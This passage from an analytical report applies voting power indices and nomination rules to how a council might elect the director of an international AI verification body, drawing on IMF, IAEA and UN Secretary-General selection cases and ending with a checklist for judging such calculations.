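| Plurality with a runoff | 67% | 22% | 72% | 12% | 44% | 25% |

The last-choice figures follow from Mayer and Napel's two sets of results. A director's chance of getting its second choice is twice the difference between its score and its chance of getting its first choice. Its chance of getting its last choice is 100% minus its chances of getting its first and second.

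Plurality gives the United States its best chance of electing its favourite candidate, while pairwise comparison gives it the best protection against the candidate it likes least. For China, avoiding plurality only slightly reduces the chance of electing its favourite, and cuts the risk of electing the candidate it likes least by about three percentage points.

These differences look small, but Kurz and colleagues found that for 20 of the 24 directors, changing the procedure affected influence more than the 2016 reform of voting weights did. China was one of the exceptions, because the reform raised its influence by more than half. Negotiators should therefore specify how to count votes in a three-candidate election, as well as setting the voting weights. The results are less useful for predicting a particular contest, since the simulations ignore alliances and assume that directors rank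 candidates independently.

### A council that nominates and an assembly that confirms

At the IAEA and the OPCW, a candidate must win a vote in both a council and a larger assembly. A group can therefore block an appointment by blocking either vote, but it must win both to install its own candidate.

Suppose the example council needs ten votes to recommend a director, and an assembly of 45 states, including the fifteen on the council, needs a majority of 23 to confirm the choice. Six council members can then block a candidate whom the other 39 states support, while blocking in the assembly takes 23 states. To install a candidate, a group with exactly ten council votes also needs thirteen states from outside the council.

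If every state votes independently with even odds and votes the same way at both stages, an analyst can treat the two stages as one game. For each number *k* of yes votes in the council from ten to fifteen, the analyst multiplies the chance of getting *k* by the chance that at least 23 − *k* of the other thirty states vote yes, then adds the results. The candidate succeeds 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent if the council decides alone.

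| | Blocking power | Capture power |
|---|---|---|
| Council member, council decides alone | 40.5% | 7.2% |
| Council member, with assembly confirmation | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| State outside the council, with assembly confirmation | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The assembly's vote makes capture slightly harder but leaves most of the power with the council. A council seat is worth nearly nine times as much as a vote in the assembly alone. This ratio understates the council's advantage, because the council can choose among several candidates while the assembly votes on only one.

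### The Secretary-General's selection

The UN selects its Secretary-General this way, with vetoes added at the council stage. Member states nominate candidates, alone or in groups, and each candidate submits a vision statement and discloses campaign financing, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The candidates then answer questions in public dialogues before the General Assembly. The Security Council narrows the field in secret straw polls, in which members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion".

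Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the first poll of 2026, on 30 July, with ten favourable votes. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana overtook her in August, but Grynspan regained the lead in September by nine votes to eight (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). In the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used ballots of a different colour for the first time. These showed that two of the five opposed Grynspan, according to Massoud's *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote* (2026).

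The Council went back to plain ballots when new candidates joined. Grynspan's support reached 12 to 3 in the eighth poll, according to Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026). Because plain ballots don't separate out permanent members' votes, anywhere from none to all three of the votes against her could have come from members with a veto. Two permanent members opposed her again on 20 November, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters for a report carried by The Straits Times, *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026).

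ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for the tenth poll, on 30 November:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had the most support, but Nusseibeh was arguably closer to winning. If the one permanent member opposing Nusseibeh had switched to supporting her, she would have had the nine votes she needed and faced no veto. Grynspan needed two permanent members to drop their opposition. Ten days earlier, Nusseibeh had faced three potential vetoes. A power index would not show this drop from three to one, because it would give each permanent member 100 percent blocking power throughout.

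The Council had still not recommended anyone by 5 December, and Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group thought the standoff could draw in even more candidates.

The General Assembly can do little about any of this before it receives a recommendation. It has never rejected the Council's choice, according to The Straits Times, and *Will the General Assembly Continue to be Subservient to the P-5* (Deen, 2026) describes its role as subservient. Its vote may still matter, because the Council may avoid candidates whom most states would refuse. But a single permanent member can block a candidate in the Council, while a rejection in the Assembly would require a very large number of governments to defy all five permanent members at once.

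Gowan partly defends the process, suggesting that its messiness may be necessary to produce a leader the great powers will listen to. The same argument would apply to an AI inspectorate if a deputy could run inspections during the selection.

### Control of the shortlist

A count of swings does not measure the power to keep rivals off the ballot, which has mattered a great deal at the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF's head has always been European, and the World Bank's has always been American, apart from a few weeks under an acting president. Bretton Woods Project's *Tout change et rien change pas* (2019) traces this to a "gentleman's agreement" dating from the two institutions' creation in 1944. Mayer and Napel note that European governments settled on the IMF's candidate in informal coordination with Washington. A power index for the board's vote would show that a director from Asia or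 Africa could win, although none ever has.

The IMF's 2016 rules called for an open process "without geographical preferences". But the board shortlists candidates according to the directors' support, taking their voting weights into account, so the largest members have extra influence over both the shortlist and the final vote. Woods (2024) welcomed the board's reappointment of Kristalina Georgieva that year but still described the process as European-dominated.

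In the example council, control of the shortlist can decide the result. If the list has two names and a simple majority picks between them, the neutral candidate wins whenever they are listed. If Washington can keep the neutral candidate off the list, the US-backed candidate wins as long as one of the neutral candidate's three supporters prefers the US-backed candidate to the Chinese-backed one. The final vote would then make it look as if most of the council wanted the US-backed candidate, although eight of the fifteen states preferred another available candidate.

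Pressure on candidates to withdraw can have a similar effect. Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, reports that after the ninth UN poll, the US ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside". This may be a sensible way to end a deadlock, but states that judge support by first choices may push out a compromise candidate who is nearly everyone's second choice.

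An analyst should identify who can nominate a candidate, who can remove one and how many votes each step takes, and then model the final vote for every possible shortlist. If six states can keep a name off the shortlist, they have the same blocking power at that stage as under a two-thirds vote, but they may be able to use it without a recorded ballot.

Treaty drafters could let any three members put a candidate on the ballot, which would make it hard for either great power to keep a compromise candidate out. To avoid deadlock among many candidates, they could ask members separately whether they encourage each one, as the UN does. If every state in the example council encouraged its top two choices, the neutral candidate would have fifteen votes, the US-backed candidate at most ten, and the Chinese-backed candidate at most eight. The method would fail if the two larger groups encouraged only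 their favourites, as they might while each still hoped to win.

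## Testing the numbers against real behaviour

A voting game counts every possible coalition, however unlikely. When the two sides of the example council vote as blocs at a quota of ten, 63 of the 71 winning coalitions contain both sides. If the United States and China never supported the same candidate, only eight winning coalitions would remain, and candidates would win 6 percent of the time instead of 28 percent.

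The Chinese bloc's blocking power would then fall from 80 to 12.5 percent, because it would already have voted against seven of the eight winners. This doesn't mean China would be weaker, because Coleman's measure covers only candidates who win. There are 64 voting combinations in which the US bloc supports a candidate and the Chinese bloc opposes them. In 56 of these, the candidate loses but would have won with the Chinese bloc's votes.

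### Preferences and nominations

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) objected in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that power indices either ignore governments' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argued that no index, however sophisticated, can account for the strategic effects of the EU's procedures, especially changes in who sets the agenda.

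The agenda could easily decide a contest over a director. Suppose candidates lie on a scale from 0 (most lenient) to 10 (strictest), and a caretaker at 3 runs the body until the council elects someone. Each state votes for any candidate who is closer to its favourite point than the caretaker is. At a quota of ten, a director stricter than the caretaker needs the vote of the tenth-strictest state. If that state's favourite point is 5, it will support anyone between 3 and 7.

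Who becomes director depends on which state can nominate, even when the votes, the quota and the swings stay the same. If only the United States can nominate and it wants a very strict director, it can get one just below 7. If only the tenth-strictest state can nominate, the director will be at 5. If only China can nominate and it is happy with the caretaker, it will nominate nobody and the caretaker will stay.

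Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that an analyst can represent very complicated procedures by combining simple voting games. This works for a council vote followed by an assembly vote, but the combined game still starts with a proposal that somebody outside it has chosen, so Garrett and Tsebelis seem to be right about nominations.

They were less convincing about blocs. They asked why four Mediterranean governments would vote together in the EU Council if that cut their combined share of power on the Banzhaf index from 32 to 25 percent. Felsenthal and Machover pointed out that the raw Banzhaf measure rose, from 32.5 percent for the four added together to 35.5 percent for the bloc. They also warned that the sum for the four has no clear meaning, since several members can be decisive in the same vote. The bloc's share fell because other members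 gained influence too. An analyst who looked only at shares could wrongly conclude that China's partners would lose influence by forming a bloc.

### Judging a rule before anyone knows the candidates

The main defence of the standard indices is that they are meant for judging constitutions. Felsenthal and Machover argue that it would be wrong to design a voting rule around members' current friendships, which are "highly volatile and transient". Governments change, and countries that disagree about fishing may agree about something else. In their view, a state's actual power combines the power the rule gives it with what it gains or loses from other members' preferences, so an analyst needs the first part as a benchmark. Napel accepts that the indices may do little to predict a particular vote, but recommends them for identifying who gains and loses from a rule change.

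This defence only partly fits an AI verification body. Its founders would know that the United States and China were rivals, since that would be a large part of why they needed inspectors, but not who might stand for director in fifteen years or which way most small states would lean. So it makes sense to treat the candidates and the non-aligned states as unknown, but also to run the calculation with the United States and China opposed. Even their rivalry may not last as long as the treaty. When states founded the IAEA in 1957, the most important rivalry was between Washington and Moscow.

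Garrett and Tsebelis's rejoinder, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, objects that if every possible "state of the world" is treated as equally likely, the results depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014), in *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*, show that the two main indices divide them up differently. That is why the example council's power to act is 15.1 percent if members vote by coin toss but 37.5 percent if they share a leaning. An analyst who doesn't know what governments want has no reason to prefer either figure, and so has to look at how people actually vote.

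### Real votes are not coin tosses

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model on election results. If each of *n* voters tosses a coin, the winner's typical percentage lead should be proportional to *n*⁻⁰·⁵. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its typical lead should be about a sixth as large. In the state results of presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. Elections to Congress, US state legislatures and European parliaments also gave exponents closer to zero than to −0.5.

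They then removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled the congressional districts at random among the states, which removed state and regional swings too. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tosses imply. The coin-toss model therefore fails because voters tend to move together.

Gelman and colleagues, who studied citizens rather than governments, mainly conclude that giving each jurisdiction votes in proportion to its population is basically fair, while square-root weights give large jurisdictions too few votes. But both kinds of weight rest on the assumption that citizens choose their government's position by majority vote, which Chinese citizens do not.

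Governments' votes are also correlated. If each government decided by tossing a coin, a result as lopsided as the General Assembly's 117 to 2 on the AI panel would occur about once in 10³² votes.

The next table shows how much this matters for a single state in an assembly of 193, where a two-thirds majority is 129 votes. In the middle row, all states share one probability of voting yes, which varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Gelman and colleagues call this the simplest extension of the coin-toss model, but still too limited for real elections.

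| How the states vote | Chance of reaching 129 votes | Blocking power | Capture power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 0.00017% | 35% | 0.00006% |
| A shared probability close to 50% | 0.3% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Every vote total equally likely | 34% | 1% | 0.3% |

When large majorities are common, a single state can rarely change the result. Its blocking power falls by a factor of about 35 from the first row to the last, while its capture power rises several thousandfold from almost nothing. Only the number of votes needed to block stays the same, at 65.

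The problem is smaller in the example council, where the same change of model cuts one state's blocking power by a factor of less than four, but an analyst should still report it.

### Evidence from budgets, companies and a laboratory

Nobody can observe voting power directly, so researchers have looked for its effects. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, tested whether countries with more voting power received more from the EU budget than their needs would explain. They compared each country's share of spending from 1976 to 2001 with its Shapley–Shubik index and with two measures of need, its share of farm output and its relative income. They attributed at least 60 percent of spending to power and the rest to need. When they used power measures that allowed governments with similar preferences to vote together, they attributed as much as 90 percent to power.

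*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) extended the data to 2012, giving 575 annual observations. Using Kauppi and Widgrén's method, it found that a country with one more percentage point of voting power received 0.55 percentage points more of the budget, with farm output and income held constant. Statistical methods better suited to shares reduced the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.43 points.

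They also tried another measure, the nucleolus, which comes from the theory of bargaining over a fixed sum. In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, it gives A all the power, compared with 67 percent on Shapley–Shubik, because B and C can keep underbidding each other to join A. With this measure, an extra point of power brought only 0.13 to 0.16 extra points of the budget, and need mattered more. Voting power still had an effect, and both measures explained the budget better than raw voting weights did.

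This is fairly good evidence that voting rules affect who gets what, but it is weaker than one would expect from 575 observations. A country's voting power changed only when the EU changed its rules or admitted members, so the data contain far fewer separate tests. Large countries also have more votes, so some of the apparent effect of voting power may come from another advantage of size. The result also concerns how a budget is divided, which makes it more relevant to bargaining over deputy posts and regional offices than to the choice of a strict or lenient director.

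Leech's study of shareholders in 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986 provides evidence about influence over decisions. Leech drew criteria for judging a voting power index from earlier research on corporate control and from the London Stock Exchange, which treated 30 percent of the votes as a controlling holding. Under these criteria, the largest shareholder's index should be close to 100 percent almost always if the shareholder holds more than 30 percent of the votes, often if the holding is 20 to 30 percent, and almost never if it is less than 15 percent.

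Two of the companies show why the Banzhaf index did better. The largest shareholder in Sun Life had 22 percent of the votes and the next largest had 3.5 percent. In Liberty, two shareholders had nearly 23 percent each. We would expect the largest shareholder to control Sun Life but to face a serious rival in Liberty. The Banzhaf index gave the largest shareholder at least 98 percent of the power in Sun Life but only 20 to 23 percent in Liberty. The Shapley–Shubik index gave 28 and 25 percent, so by that measure the rival made hardly any difference.

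The Banzhaf index thus matched expert opinion about who controlled companies, but that does not show that it predicts votes. Leech could not use records of shareholder meetings, partly because many fund managers avoided voting and pressured management privately.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment in which people controlling blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the participants' voting power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. The experimenters had tried to remove every political force except the trading of votes, so the result supports the two indices but can't show how much these calculations matter among governments with alliances and grudges.

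Like the OPCW's council, the IMF rarely votes. Leech argues that its members seldom need to, because they understand their relative voting strengths. Pogorelskiy (2010), in *Implications of the Quota & Voice Reform of the IMF*, adds that the fund treats a decision as accepted once informal support reaches the required majority. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since a government may stay silent because it agrees or because it knows it would lose.

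### Measures that include preferences

Some researchers have responded to these objections by adding preferences to the calculation. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt place every state, the proposal and the status quo on a map of possible policies, and each state votes for whichever of the two is closer to its favourite point. They then measure how far the result is, on average, from that favourite point:

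strategic power = (*D*₀ − *D*) / *D*₀

Here *D* is the average distance for the state being measured, and *D*₀ is the average for a voter with no influence. In the simplest case, the map has two points, and the distance is 0 if the state gets its way and 1 if it does not. A member of the example council, voting independently at a quota of ten, gets its way 56.1 percent of the time, so *D* is 0.439. A voter with no influence gets its way half the time, so *D*₀ is 0.5. The member's strategic power is therefore 0.061/0.5, or 12.2 percent, which is also its raw Banzhaf measure.

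Felsenthal and Machover proved that on any perfectly symmetrical map with random positions, strategic power equals the raw Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. A spatial model therefore adds something only if the analyst has information to put into it. For an AI body, the analyst would need to know how strict each government wants inspections to be, where each candidate stands, what would happen if nobody won, and who could nominate. Ideal points from General Assembly votes could help with the first, but a close American ally with its own data centres might still want a lenient inspector. Felsenthal and Machover like the approach but doubt that it is practical, because the choice of map and probabilities largely determines the answer.

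Fuad Aleskerov's indices instead keep the count of swings but adjust it for how willing voters are to work together. Suppose that in the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A and B refuse to form a coalition unless C joins them. Then the only winning coalitions are A with C and all three together. A has two swings, C has one and B has none, despite its 49 votes. *Power Indices Taking into Account Agents' Preferences* gives the real case of the Russian Communist Party, which had about 35 percent of the seats in the parliament of 1997–2000 but almost no power.

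Willingness can also be a matter of degree. Pogorelskiy estimates it from trade. A country's tie to a partner is the share of its exports within the group that goes to that partner, and its willingness to join a coalition is the average of its ties to the other members. The index is

preference-based power = (willingness added up over all the voter's swings) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

If willingness were always 1, this would be the raw Banzhaf measure. Suppose A sends 20 percent of its exports to B and 80 percent to C, B splits its exports equally between A and C, and C sends 90 percent of its exports to A. A's three swings add up to 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.5, B's one swing counts for 0.5, and C's one swing counts for 0.9. A therefore has 52 percent of the power, B 17 percent and C 31 percent, compared with 60, 20 and 20 percent on the Banzhaf index.

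These adjustments can change who ranks first in voting power. Aleskerov, Kalyagin and Pogorelskiy found in *Actual Voting Power of the IMF Members Based on Their Political-Economic Integration* that when a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, the group of countries led by the Netherlands has the largest share of power on the IMF's board, whereas the Banzhaf index puts the United States first. Petróczy reports that later work with trade data found that preferences matter more as the quota rises, especially for smaller countries. Results for an AI body with a quota of two-thirds or higher are therefore likely to depend on how the analyst measures ties between countries.

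Trade would be a poor measure for that purpose, because the United States and China trade heavily with each other and would look like partners. In *Power distribution analysis in the international monetary fund*, Aleskerov, Kalyagin and Pogorel'skii instead used joint membership of other organisations and regional proximity. For an AI body, an analyst could combine membership of rival AI initiatives with votes on which Washington and Beijing disagreed. It would be worth running the index on each kind of data separately, because a ranking that changes with the data is weak evidence about the rule.

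### Power outside the vote

The United States voted against the UN's AI panel in February 2026. Explaining the vote, the US diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, AP reported. A voting game cannot represent that position because it assumes that the losing side accepts the result, whereas a great power that lost a vote on the director would have several other options.

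The United States or China could withhold money or refuse to let inspectors in. At the UN's current contribution rates, each could stop about a fifth of the budget without winning a vote. A director whom Beijing had opposed might take office and then be unable to visit a Chinese data centre, so the winning coalition would have gained little.

A great power could also threaten to leave. If the others believed the threat and thought the body useless without that country, the threat would work like a veto. But a government that left would lose information about its rival's data centres, so the threat is believable only if it finds a candidate intolerable. An analyst can allow for this by calculating voting power both with and without vetoes for the two great powers, and reporting the range.

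Finally, a great power could privately pressure other voters by offering chips or loans, or by threatening to withdraw them. An analyst can test the effect by moving states between groups. If Washington could count on two of the six non-aligned states in every vote, the US side would have seven votes and a veto, and Chinese blocking power would fall to 52 percent. A secret ballot would make such pressure less reliable.

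### A checklist for judging a calculation

Suppose a newspaper reports that China would have "34 percent of the power" over the choice of director. A reader can test the claim with six questions:

1. **What is the game?** The figure should be for a particular vote, such as a yes-or-no vote in a council of fifteen to appoint one candidate. It says nothing about removal under another quota, or about a contest among three candidates.
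2. **What is the quota a share of?** Ten votes is two-thirds of all fifteen members. If the treaty means two-thirds of votes cast, the calculation holds only when nobody abstains or stays away.
3. **Who is in each bloc?** The figure gives China three loyal partners and the United States four. If China's partners were non-aligned, its share would be about 7 percent. The analyst should name the states and give the evidence for placing them.
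4. **Which index is it?** The Banzhaf index gives 34 percent and Shapley–Shubik 27 percent. Neither shows that the Chinese bloc has 80 percent blocking power and 31 percent capture power, which are more useful to a government deciding whether to sign.
5. **How much does the answer change?** The analyst should move at least one seat, try another quota and drop the assumption of independent votes. In particular, the results should include a case in which the United States and China never support the same candidate.
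6. **What does the calculation leave out?** It should state who can nominate, what happens if the vote fails, and whether a losing government could stop paying, shut out the inspectors or leave.
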